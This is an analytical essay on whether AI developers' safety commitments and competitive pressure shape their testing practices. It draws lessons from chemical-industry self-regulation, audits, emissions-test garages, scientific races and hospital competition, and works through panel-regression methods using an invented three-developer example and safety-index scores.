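In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care and required every member to follow it.

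The code had some of the weaknesses of today's AI safety frameworks. It listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions, so each company decided how much to reduce its waste. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could satisfy one clause by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress once a year. No outsider had to check the grades, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

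King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions reports that American factories must file by law. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size that made similar products. The companies that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than expected for their line of business. AI pledges, by contrast, seem to attract companies that already have better practices, as Wang and colleagues suspected of the early White House signatories. Simply comparing members with non-members could therefore understate the benefit of a chemical pledge and overstate that of an AI pledge.

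Before 1990, members of the association and other companies reduced their emissions at similar rates. From 1990 on, the yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside scrutiny to the companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect on emissions across the industry. The same could happen in AI if journalists and regulators concentrate on developers without a safety framework.

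King and Lenox also added a constant for each company, so the estimate depended only on companies that joined or quit after 1990. Members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.15 to +0.01, on a scale where yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.40. This is compatible with membership having slowed improvement, had no effect, or sped it up very slightly.

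*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, better accounts for the fact that companies choose whether to join a self-regulation programme. A company joins on behalf of all its plants, so conditions at one plant can bring another into the programme. In the paper's example, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join, but gives it no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. Researchers can therefore use the Louisiana plant to estimate the effect of membership, but only if cleaner technology doesn't spread from one plant to the other.

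Their data cover 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before the adjustment, members' plants appeared to pollute about a quarter more per employee than comparable plants. Afterwards the difference was 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval that included zero and, at its most favourable end, a reduction of 2 percent. With a larger sample of 3,278 plants, the two economists later estimated that membership raised pollution by 15.9 percent, equivalent to about four years of the industry's usual reductions. The size of the increase is uncertain, but neither analysis found that membership reduced pollution. Companies may have treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up, or regulators may have watched members less closely.

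AI developers have no equivalent of the plant in Louisiana. The same executives decide what a developer promises and what it releases, and a method developed for one model can soon be used on the next.

### The same programme, with fewer accidents

The programme also covered industrial accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same period and reached a much more favourable conclusion. Slides on the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define a reportable accident as one that causes at least one death or three hospitalizations.

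Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that membership in the programme reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent. Their estimate relies on pressure from pollution regulators, which affects whether a company joins but should not directly affect its accidents. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 per 100 plants. They also report that accidents involving process safety or violations of the code fell by 5.75 per 100 plants, almost twice the fall in all accidents. The two figures can't both describe the same plants unless other kinds of accident became more common. The evidence that the programme prevented accidents is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many it prevented.

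There are two possible reasons why the same promise reduced accidents but not pollution. In their paper on pollution, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that the industry created the programme in response to Bhopal, so managers may have given priority to the codes on accidents. Companies also have their own reasons to prevent explosions, which can kill their workers and stop production, whereas neighbours breathe most of the pollution. A promise may work better when it helps managers do something that already benefits the company, although neither study tested this explanation.

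For AI, the accident result is the more encouraging of the two, and it came before the programme required outside certification. But it is obvious where a chemical accident happened and which company was responsible. If a criminal used an AI model to help make a weapon, investigators might never learn which model it was, and the developer would then face few consequences.

### What audits and penalties add

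Unlike an unchecked promise, certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires a facility to pass an outside audit of its procedures. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) nevertheless calls it a programme with a "weak sword", because its monitoring and sanctions are weak. The study covered over 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others. A companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified facilities also complied better with clean air law than they would have without joining.

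Both studies depended on having thousands of facilities under the same law, some certified and some not. Potoski and Prakash adjusted for each facility's history of compliance, but this can miss recent changes. A plant that has just hired a conscientious manager might seek certification and reduce its emissions, even if the certificate had no effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a less favourable result from a study of paper mills in Quebec, in which certified mills increased their pollution relative to the others.

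Responsible Care later provided a more direct test of auditing, because it made third-party certification mandatory for members in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the result is evidence against the idea that audits are sufficient to improve safety. This result is also harder to attribute to the character of the companies than the ISO result is, because existing members had to accept the audits whether or not they wanted them.

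Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through on this commitment when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Regulators choose which facilities to monitor, so part of the difference linked to monitoring may reflect the kind of facility they chose. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but can't replace enforcement.

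Companies with poor compliance records did not follow through on their promises, so an AI developer's record on earlier promises may help predict whether it will keep a new one. An analyst who ignores that record could credit the new promise for good habits the developer already had.

The American nuclear industry combined inspection with a credible penalty. After the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care. INPO usually dealt with its members directly, but it twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose account they use, judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He had no comparable group of reactors outside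 INPO, so his evidence is a detailed history rather than an estimate of its effect.

| Programme and outcome | Outside check | Penalty for failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, pollution to 2001 | None required | Expulsion on paper, never used by 2000 | No reduction, perhaps an increase |
| Responsible Care, accidents to 2001 | None required | The same | Fewer accidents, number uncertain |
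| Responsible Care, accidents after 2005 | Mandatory certification | Loss of certification | No detectable further effect |
| ISO 14001, emissions | Audit before certification | Weak | Larger reductions in the United States |
| INPO, reactor safety | Inspections by the industry's own body | Referral to a regulator that can close a plant | Success, according to a case study |

The table doesn't support a simple rule that audited promises work and unaudited ones fail, since two of the accident results contradict it. Penalties seem more likely to matter, because the only programme that could lead to a shutdown also has the most favourable verdict, but that is a single case. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes have clear and impartial evaluation, as well as pressure from campaigners or a possible law to give the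 findings consequences.

Most promises by AI developers lack one or both, except those covered by laws such as California's SB 53. Outside testers now examine some models before release, but after a bad result the developer only has to do what its own framework requires.

### When the inspected choose the inspector

Car owners in many places must have their vehicle's emissions tested, and private garages compete to do the testing. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which gave them good reason to be lenient.

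The study was possible because there were many tests, and because some garages had many rivals and others had few. The main difficulty is that garages with many rivals may also test different cars, such as newer ones, which should pass more often. Records of each vehicle help correct for this, but not for differences in how well owners maintained their cars.

Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* also found evidence of leniency. The number of test results dropped abruptly at the legal limit, as would happen if inspectors were helping borderline cars pass. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

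Researchers could look for the same pattern in AI safety tests, where developers have a motive to report that a model is just below a danger threshold. They would need many results, because a single score just below a threshold, like that of xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, could easily be a coincidence. If a few hundred results from many models included an unusual number just below the thresholds, that would be hard to explain except by that motive.

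Audits of AI developers could have the same problem as the garages, which are independent of the car owner but still bend the rules because the owner can take the car elsewhere next year. The White House accord of September 2026 covers audits, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already paid outside testers. If AI developers choose and pay auditors who compete for their business, having more auditors could make audits more lenient. A public body that assigned the auditors would remove the incentive to be lenient to win business.

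### Racing to be first

AI developers are more like scientists racing to publish a discovery than like garages. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive assigns each structure objective measures of quality, so researchers can tell careful work from hasty work.

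In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project. More time improves the result but increases the risk that a rival publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the work that matters most. The data matched this prediction: protein structures with higher scientific potential drew more competition, and scientists finished them sooner and at lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures produced since 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

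Work on promising proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to study. Hill and Stein therefore looked separately at scientists whose jobs give them less reason to care about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of these scientists' work would fall just as much on promising proteins. It fell less, which suggests that competition to publish first was partly responsible.

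The biologists' behaviour suggests that people may cut corners in a race even when coming second still brings much of the reward. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier paper on the same field, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. This is relevant to AI because Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the whole prize to the winner, while AI customers may not all move to whichever company is slightly ahead.

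AI has no good equivalent of the scientists who cared less about being first. Universities and nonprofit laboratories also train models, but seldom at the frontier, so their models pose different dangers. Researchers could instead compare releases by the same developer, such as a coding model that faces several close rivals and a specialized scientific model that faces none. They would also need a measure of quality as objective as the archive's. The number of days spent testing and the completeness of a safety report would be much cruder measures.

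Poor protein structures can also be replaced later, at a cost of roughly the $1.5–8.8 billion, but no amount of money can undo a catastrophe. AI developers therefore have more reason than biologists not to rush, if they expect to bear the consequences themselves.

### When competition saved lives

Competition has had the opposite effect on some hospitals. In 2006 the English government introduced a reform that encouraged public hospitals to compete for patients by letting patients choose where to have planned treatment. The government set the prices, so hospitals could not compete on price. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals with many potential rivals nearby to hospitals with few, before and after the reform.

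One study found that patients became less likely to die at hospitals in areas where competition was more feasible, and that they went home sooner and cost no more to treat. The study measured quality partly by deaths after heart attacks. Heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital, so those deaths help show whether care improved in general without the result being skewed by hospitals attracting healthier patients.

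The design was strong because the reform came from outside the hospitals, took effect at a known time and affected some areas much more than others. Its weakness is that hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in cities, so anything else that improved urban hospitals in those years would be mistaken for an effect of competition. AI has had no comparable reform. The closest equivalent might be the free release of a strong model that increases competition in one line of business, such as coding tools, but not in others.

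Garages and hospitals responded to competition in opposite ways, though neither could compete freely on price. Competition seems to have given customers in both industries more of what they wanted. Patients want to survive, while drivers want to pass the emissions test, even though the pollution from their cars harms other people. AI companies' customers want reliable models but may resent filters that block harmless requests. The two studies therefore fit the prediction, from Tsoy's model and the research on insurance, that competition does more for everyday reliability than for protection against catastrophic misuse.

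### From thousands of plants to a dozen developers

Most of these researchers had three advantages: they could compare many units, they had a record of the outcome that did not depend on the stated commitment, and the units differed in their exposure to the commitment or to competition.

| Setting | Units | Who recorded the outcome | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, pollution | 3,606 facilities | Companies, under a legal duty | Membership |
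| Responsible Care, accidents | 2,963 plants | Companies, under a legal duty | Membership |
| Vehicle inspections | Over 11,000 facilities | The garages | Number of competitors |
| Protein structures | The contents of a public archive | The archive, by standard measures | Scientific potential and career incentives |
| AI developers | 12 with a safety framework | Mostly the developers | Promises, lead and number of close rivals |

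The outcome measure is the easiest of the three to improve. Chemical companies also reported on themselves, but they had to answer the same questions every year and faced legal penalties if they lied. A rule requiring every AI developer to report its testing dates, outside testers and serious incidents in a standard form would give researchers similar data.

A study of AI has to look at precautions rather than accidents, because the twelve developers with a framework are too few to compare with three thousand chemical plants. Suppose these developers had serious accidents as often as the plants did. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's larger estimate implies about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, so twelve developers would have about 2.6 in five years. If a framework prevented 69.3 percent of them, they would have 0.8. The chance of seeing no accidents in those five years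 would be 8 percent without the framework and 45 percent with it, so five years without an accident would be at most weak evidence that it worked. With the smaller estimate, the expected number would fall only from 2.6 to 2.2, which is too small a difference for researchers to detect. King and Lenox chose to study emissions in the chemical industry rather than accidents for a similar reason, since rare events reveal little about a company.

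Differences in exposure are also scarcer among AI developers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain that they studied the chemical industry because in concentrated industries almost every company tends to adopt a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. The same difficulty applies to the Seoul pledge, which leading AI developers adopted together.

Companies in a small industry may nevertheless find it easier to keep their promises. In a large group, each company can leave the effort to others. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a smaller group, one or two members may care enough about the common benefit to do more than their share. A few developers can also watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical companies. INPO is the encouraging precedent, since it has few members and a rare, severe accident would discredit all of them.

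INPO had two advantages that AI developers lack. Regulation limited economic competition between its members, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs did not have to fear losing customers to a rival. A regulator could also close plants. AI developers compete fiercely, and competition law may stop them from punishing one another, as it restricted what the chemical association could do to its members. They could copy INPO's inspections on their own, but they would need a government's help to limit competition or create a regulator with the power to shut them down.

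It is harder to say whether a bad reputation will discipline AI developers. King and Lenox point out that the chemical industry organized to protect its reputation rather than the air and water, and that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think. This is easiest when outsiders can't measure the harm. Chemical companies had to publish their emissions, so researchers could discover that the trade association's members were doing no better than other companies. If an AI developer quietly shortened its tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, no comparable public data would reveal the change.

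## Building the panel model

Developers that make more safety commitments may be more careful than others, even if individual developers don't become more careful when they add commitments. A panel model therefore has to separate differences between developers from changes within each developer over time, for both commitments and competitive pressure, while accounting for other influences on testing. An invented panel of three developers shows how the calculation works and how easily it can mislead. Real safety scores are also harder to model because they differ greatly between developers but change little from year to year.

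### Releases or quarters

Each row of data could describe one developer in one quarter, or one model release. Quarterly rows suit figures that exist whether or not a developer releases anything, such as its revenue or the strength of its framework, and they give every developer the same number of rows. But testing before release only happens when there is a model to release. If a developer released models in five of twelve quarters and the analyst filled the other seven with the last known value, the data would have twelve rows but only five measurements of testing, and the study would look more precise than it was.

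If each row in the panel is a model release, the analyst can look up which safety commitment was in force and how close rivals were when testing began. But this leaves out shelved models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, and gives more weight to developers with many releases.

Releases are the better unit for outcomes such as weeks of testing. The analyst can group them by quarter, merge variants that a developer tested together, add any known shelved models, and weight the rows to count each developer equally. Index grades have to stay as one row per developer and edition.

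The data on safety commitments cover only a short period. Seven of the twelve developers published their first framework in February 2025, so a panel starting in 2023 would begin with two years in which most of the developers had no framework.

### The equation

For each developer and period, the model is

practice = developer constant + period constant + *b* × earlier commitment + *c* × earlier pressure + *d* × earlier commitment × earlier pressure + controls + error.

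The developer constant stands for everything about a developer that stays the same throughout the study, such as regulation in its home country, as long as the rules don't change. *Panel Data and Unobservable Individual Effects* (Hausman and Taylor, 1981) describes controlling for such hidden traits as an important purpose of panel data, since the traits may be related to the predictors.

The period constant represents whatever affects all developers equally in a given quarter, including any pressure they share. Suppose the pressure on a developer is *K* + *S*, where *K* is common to all developers that quarter and *S* is specific to that developer. The pressure term is then *cK* + *cS*. Since *cK* is the same for every developer, the equation can't separate it from the period constant.

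The coefficient *b* is the difference in practice associated with one more point of commitment, and *c* is the difference associated with one more point of pressure. Because the equation includes a product term, each coefficient describes a developer that scores zero on the other factor. Hardly any developer scores zero on both scales, so analysts usually subtract the average from commitment and pressure first to make *b* and *c* describe a typical developer.

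The product term lets the effect of pressure depend on a developer's commitments. Suppose that, without subtracting averages, *c* is −1 and *d* is +0.1. One more point of pressure then cuts testing by 0.8 weeks at a developer with a commitment score of 2, because −1 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.8, but by only 0.2 weeks at one with a score of 8. The binding account also predicts that commitments reduce the effect of pressure, but it predicts that practice holds as pressure rises and then drops suddenly. The analyst could look for that drop by dividing pressure into bands.

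Controls are other measured influences on safety practice, such as how dangerous the AI model is, new legal duties and recent incidents. They should not include the means by which competitive pressure affects practice. If a close rival leads a developer to move its testers to product work, controlling for the number of testers would hide part of the rival's effect. The commitment term can also hide part of that effect if the rival's arrival led the developer to weaken its promise. An analyst who wants to measure the whole effect of pressure should therefore use the promise as it stood before the rival arrived.

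The error is what remains, including chance and mistakes in measuring practice. Using earlier promises keeps the model from attributing testing to a promise made afterward, but that alone doesn't make *b* and *c* trustworthy. *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data* (2026) gives strict exogeneity as a sufficient condition, meaning that the error in any period is unrelated to the predictors in every period, including later ones. A developer violates this condition if it tests too little in spring and therefore weakens its promise in summer.

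### Three developers over two periods

This example uses Aster and Birch again, with new figures, and adds a third invented developer, Cedar. The scores run from 0 to 10. In each period, the analyst measured commitment and pressure shortly before practice.

| Developer | Commitment | Pressure | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 8 → 6 (−2) | 2 → 4 (+2) | 8 → 7 (−1) |
| Birch | 5 → 5 (0) | 3 → 6 (+3) | 5 → 3.5 (−1.5) |
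| Cedar | 2 → 4 (+2) | 4 → 5 (+1) | 2 → 1.5 (−0.5) |

In period one, practice equals both commitment and 14 − 3 × pressure for all three developers. Since commitment and pressure are exact functions of each other, no calculation on these three rows could show which one matters.

The changes look much more informative. Practice falls by exactly 0.5 for each one-point rise in pressure, which gives falls of 1 at Aster, 1.5 at Birch and 0.5 at Cedar. Changes in commitment explain nothing further. Practice fell most at Birch, which kept its promise unchanged, and it fell at Cedar even though Cedar strengthened its promise. In the equation without the product term, *b* is 0 and *c* is −0.5.

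Some of the pressure in this example is common to all three developers. On average, pressure rose by 2 points and practice fell by 1, and the period constants remove both averages. Compared with those averages, Birch's pressure rose by 1 point more and its practice fell by 0.5 more, while Cedar's pressure rose by 1 point less and its practice fell by 0.5 less. Aster matches both averages, so it adds nothing to the comparison. The average 1-point fall in practice might be the most important effect of competition in the panel, but it might equally come from something else that changed for all three.

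Kropko and Kubinec (2020) argue in *Interpretation and identification of within-unit and cross-sectional variation in panel data models* that the choice of constants determines what the estimates measure. The table shows the result of each choice for the six rows.

| Constants | Question | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A mixture of the questions below | 0.98 | −0.57 |
| Period only | Which developers are more careful at a given time? | 0.89 | −0.82 |
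| Developer only | When does a developer become more or less careful? | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both | Does practice fall more where pressure rises more than elsewhere? | 0 | −0.5 |

Kropko and Kubinec advise against using both sets of constants unless the result matches the researcher's question, because the estimate blends comparisons over time with comparisons between units and is hard to put into words. For AI developers, the question in the last row is sensible, and the period constants control for new laws and shared testing tools. But an evaluator wants to know what a developer will do when pressure rises at all, whether on every developer or only on that one, and the question in the last row doesn't quite cover that. A study should therefore also report the version with only developer constants, and warn that this version may attribute the effects of other events to pressure.

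### Why three changes can't settle it

The perfect fit in the changes is no evidence for the model. With both sets of constants, the analyst fits three numbers (the common change, *b* and *c*) to three changes. Three numbers can nearly always reproduce three changes exactly, even random ones. With the product term added, there would be four numbers to fit, and infinitely many combinations would work.

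The estimates are also very sensitive to error. Suppose the analyst had scored Aster's practice in period two at 6.5 instead of 7, and Birch's at 4 instead of 3.5. The changes in practice would then be −1.5, −1 and −0.5, which equal −1 + 0.25 × the change in commitment. The fit is still perfect, but commitments now explain all the differences between the developers and pressure adds nothing. Two half-point errors, each smaller than many disagreements between careful coders, would reverse the conclusion.

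Even with perfect measurement, coincidence would still be a good explanation. If practice had changed for reasons unrelated to pressure, the three falls would have matched the three rises in pressure in order of size one time in six. Any other event that affected Birch most and Cedar least, such as the loss of testing staff, would fit the data as well as pressure does.

A real panel would have more rows, but the constants would use up many of them. With twelve developers and twelve quarters, the equation has 23 constants to estimate in addition to any effects. More releases would mainly improve the estimate of pressure's effect, since there would still be only 19 framework revisions.

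### How little the safety scores change

The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in its Summer 2025 index and again a year later. Their overall scores show how much variation is available for each comparison.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.65 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 2.19 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | 1.89 | +0.25 |
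| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.19 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | 0.94 | −0.58 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.75 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.42 | +0.10 |

The squared distances of the fourteen scores from their overall average of 1.43 add up to about 8.4. Differences between the companies' own averages account for 8.1 of this, and the movements of companies around their own averages account for 0.29, so only 3.4 percent of the variance is within companies. Removing the small change common to all seven companies lowers the share to 3.2 percent.

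Including a constant for each developer removes the other 97 percent of the variation. This is intentional, because lasting differences between companies may have many causes, but it leaves little variation to analyze. xAI accounts for 58 percent of what remains, and without xAI the within-company share would be 1.6 percent. Part of xAI's fall may reflect its decision to stop answering the institute's survey.

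Some of the rest is probably measurement error. Between the two editions, the Future of Life Institute raised the number of indicators from 33 to 37, and only four reviewers served both times. If each overall score had a typical error of 0.15 points, half the step from a C to a C+, errors alone would produce, on average, 55 percent of the movement within companies. A typical error of 0.2 would produce nearly all of it. Random errors in practice scores don't bias *b* or *c*, but they can make both estimates too imprecise to use.

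Adding the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition raises the within-company share to about 6 percent, though this isn't clearly an improvement. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in the winter edition, then fell to 0.47 in the next. A change in the evidence or the grading seems a more likely cause than the company overhauling its safety practice and undoing the overhaul within a year.

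The overall scores also count promises. With only the two domains that measure practice, Risk Assessment and Current Harms, the within-company share of variance falls to about 2 percent in the two summer editions. Safety framework grades moved more, with 9 percent of their variance within companies. About half of that was a rise common to the whole group. SaferAI supplied the framework grades in 2025, and the institute's own reviewers gave them in 2026. Period constants remove the effect of a more generous grader if the grader was equally generous to every company.

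Developers' scores are not always this stable. Among the six companies that the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored in 2023, 2024 and 2025, Meta fell from first place to last and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last, according to Wan and colleagues. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. Stanford (2025) attributes these movements to major changes in what companies disclose, such as the lack of a technical report for Meta's Llama 4, although the indicators changed too. The safety index may move less partly because it averages six domains, so improving by a full letter grade in one domain raises a company's overall score by only 0.17.

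Safety practice may respond slowly to promises and pressure, so stable practice scores don't show that these have no effect. *Robust Estimation for Linear Panel Data Models* (2020) describes a study of demand in several countries, where differences between countries could be read as long-run effects and changes within them as short-run effects. If a promise leads a developer to hire specialists who improve its testing over five years, a two-year panel with developer constants could miss almost all of the benefit.

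### Keeping both comparisons

The two comparisons can point in opposite directions. In American politics, for example, richer states tend to elect Democrats, but within a state, richer voters tend to support Republicans (Bell, Fairbrother and Jones, 2019, *Fixed and random effects models*). A single number combining the two patterns would describe neither of them.

Bell and colleagues recommend a model that splits each predictor into a unit's average and its deviation from that average, with a separate coefficient for each part. For AI developers, leaving out the product term and controls, it is

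practice = period constant + *b*₁ × (commitment − developer's average commitment) + *b*₂ × developer's average commitment + *c*₁ × (pressure − developer's average pressure) + *c*₂ × developer's average pressure + developer term + error.

The evaluator's question concerns *b*₁ and *c*₁, and the hospital's concerns *b*₂ and *c*₂. The model uses a developer term rather than a separate constant for each developer, because separate constants would absorb every lasting difference between developers and leave nothing from which to estimate *b*₂ and *c*₂. The term treats developers' remaining differences as draws from one bell-shaped distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average when a developer has few observations.

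For the invented panel, *b*₁ is 0, *b*₂ is 1.25, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both −0.5. As the selection account predicts, developers that promise more are much more careful, but a developer that changes its promise doesn't change its practice. Pressure works the same way in both comparisons. These estimates are as fragile as the earlier ones, since *b*₂ and *c*₂ come from only three averages.

A simpler calculation shows what happens without the split. If an analyst ignores pressure and fits one line to all six rows, each point of commitment goes with 1.175 more points of practice. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains that such a pooled figure is an average of the between and within figures, weighted by variance. Here 80 percent of the variance in commitment is between developers, where the slope is 1.44, and 20 percent is within them,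 where it is 0.125:

0.8 × 1.44 + 0.2 × 0.125 ≈ 1.175.

As an estimate of the benefit of getting a developer to strengthen its promise, 1.175 is wrong by a factor of nine. Models that separate the two parts are "unfortunately rare" in practice, according to the same paper.

Splitting the predictors does not change the comparison over time. Bell and colleagues report that it gives exactly the same *b*₁ and *c*₁ as developer constants would. *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data* extends this result to models with both developer and quarter constants, where adding the averages for each developer and each quarter gives the same slopes if every developer appears in every quarter. Data on releases have gaps, so the match may not be exact, and the analyst should run both versions.

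The split does not make the comparison between developers causal, because founders' beliefs, for example, can still affect *b*₂ and *c*₂. A public record may also misrepresent a developer. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal governance than one with more. The hospital can still use *b*₂ to identify careful developers.

One developer can dominate the comparison over time. Kropko and Kubinec show that with developer constants, the estimate is a weighted average of the developers' own slopes. A developer's weight depends on how many observations it has and how much the predictor varied. In the invented panel, Birch has no weight in the estimate for commitment because its promise never changed. Aster's slope is 0.5 and Cedar's is −0.25, which average to the 0.125 above. In real data, Anthropic would have a lot of weight because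 of its eight revisions.

Bell and colleagues describe an influential trade study that assumed democracy had the same effect on tariffs in every country. It found that countries lowered their tariffs as they became more democratic. When a reanalysis let the effect differ between countries, the estimate shrank from −0.227 to −0.143, its standard error more than doubled, and it was no longer statistically significant. Bangladesh alone had driven the result. A study of AI developers should let effects differ between developers if it has enough data, and in any case repeat the analysis with each developer left out in turn.

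### Deciding which factor predicts better

The coefficients *b* and *c* can't be compared directly, because a point of commitment and a point of pressure are different units. Analysts usually multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its predictor, which gives the effect of a typical difference. The framework scores in Stelling and colleagues' study have a standard deviation of about 8 points. If each point adds 0.3 weeks of testing, a typical difference in commitment changes testing time by 2.4 weeks. If each point of pressure removes 0.5 weeks, and pressure has a standard deviation of 4 points between developers, a typical difference in pressure changes it by 2 weeks.

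Both factors may vary less within a developer. If each has a standard deviation of 3 points over time, a typical change in promises corresponds to 0.9 weeks and a typical change in pressure to 1.5 weeks. This reverses the ranking, although the coefficients are the same. A study should therefore state which spread it used, and use the one that matches its question.

A better test of prediction is to forecast safety practice that wasn't used to fit the model. The analyst can leave out one developer, fit the model to the others and forecast practice at the one left out, then repeat this for each developer. The hospital faces the same problem when a new supplier appears. The developer constants can't help with this forecast, because the model has no constant for a developer outside the data. The analyst can also leave out the latest period and forecast it from earlier ones, or forecast one developer's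 change from the changes at the others.

Each forecast needs a simple rival that uses neither factor. The table gives the average error, in points of practice, for the invented panel.

| What the analyst forecasts | Simple rival | Commitment alone | Pressure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer left out, both periods | 3.1 (average of the others) | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Period two, from period one | 1.0 (no change) | 1.7 | 5.0 |
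| One developer's change, from the other two | 0.5 (their average change) | 1.25 | 0 |

When Aster is left out, for example, the best-fitting line for Birch and Cedar is practice = 0.75 × commitment. It predicts scores of 6 and 4.5 for Aster, whose true scores are 8 and 7. Commitment is still the better predictor of an unfamiliar developer's practice, since using pressure is slightly less accurate than using neither factor. Pressure predicts changes in practice perfectly, while using commitment to predict them is less accurate than using neither factor.

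Both factors fit period one perfectly, but each predicts period two less accurately than the assumption that every developer will do what it did last time. That assumption will be hard to beat in real data too. For the seven companies in the safety index, using the Summer 2025 score to forecast the Summer 2026 score gives an average error of 0.24 points, compared with 0.85 when using the average of the other six companies' 2026 scores. A model based on promises or pressure adds to what an evaluator already knows only if its error is below 0.24.

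Each forecast must also use only information available at the time. This rules out calculating a unit's average from the whole period, including later years, though Bell and colleagues see no problem in doing so when the aim is to describe lasting differences. It also rules out using capability scores that Epoch AI revised after the forecast date.

Some analysts prefer to divide the explained variance between the predictors, which is difficult when they overlap, as commitment and pressure do. Across the six rows of the invented panel, commitment alone explains 79 percent of the variance in practice and pressure alone explains 45 percent, but together they explain only 86 percent. Whichever factor enters the model first gets credit for the variance they share. Commitment adds 79 percentage points if it enters first and 41 if it enters second, while pressure adds 45 if first and 7 if second.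 Averaging over the two orders, as Gan did for the causes of racing, gives commitment 60 points and pressure 26.

The averages add up neatly, but they can give credit to a factor that has no effect. In the changes between the two periods, commitment alone explains 25 percent of the variance because it happens to be correlated with pressure. Averaging gives it 12.5 percent of the credit, although *b* is 0. In period one, the two factors are indistinguishable, so each gets exactly half. Someone who saw only that split might think commitment and pressure were equally important.

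The real grades also overlap heavily. Across the nine companies in the Summer 2026 index, framework grades correlate with practice grades at 0.93, so frameworks alone explain 86 percent of the variance in practice. Capability scores, which are only a rough stand-in for competitive position, correlate with practice grades at 0.84 and explain 71 percent. Together the two can't explain more than 100 percent, so at least 57 percentage points must be shared. An analyst could assign those points to either factor by entering it first. A study should therefore publish the results from both orders alongside the average, and rely more on the forecasts.

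## Separating cause from coincidence with few developers

Researchers need more than a good forecast to tell a legislator what would happen if a law made promises binding or a strong rival disappeared. They need a change in promises or pressure that came from outside the developers and affected some of them more than others. Several such changes have happened since 2025, but most roughly coincided with something else that could have affected safety practice. There are also a dozen developers at most, which makes a real effect hard to tell from chance.

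### Five ways to mistake the cause

| What may really be happening | How it would show in the data |
|---|---|
| A developer promises the testing it already does | Testing changes first and the promise follows |
| A developer that skimps on testing releases sooner and gains on its rivals | Testing falls first and the developer's position improves afterwards |
| The leaders' beliefs change, and they revise both promises and practice | Practices that the developer never promised change as much as promised ones |
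| Models become more dangerous and need more testing | Testing rises with outside measures of danger, even when promises and rivals stay the same |
| Disclosure changes but conduct doesn't | Published measures move while outside testers notice no difference |

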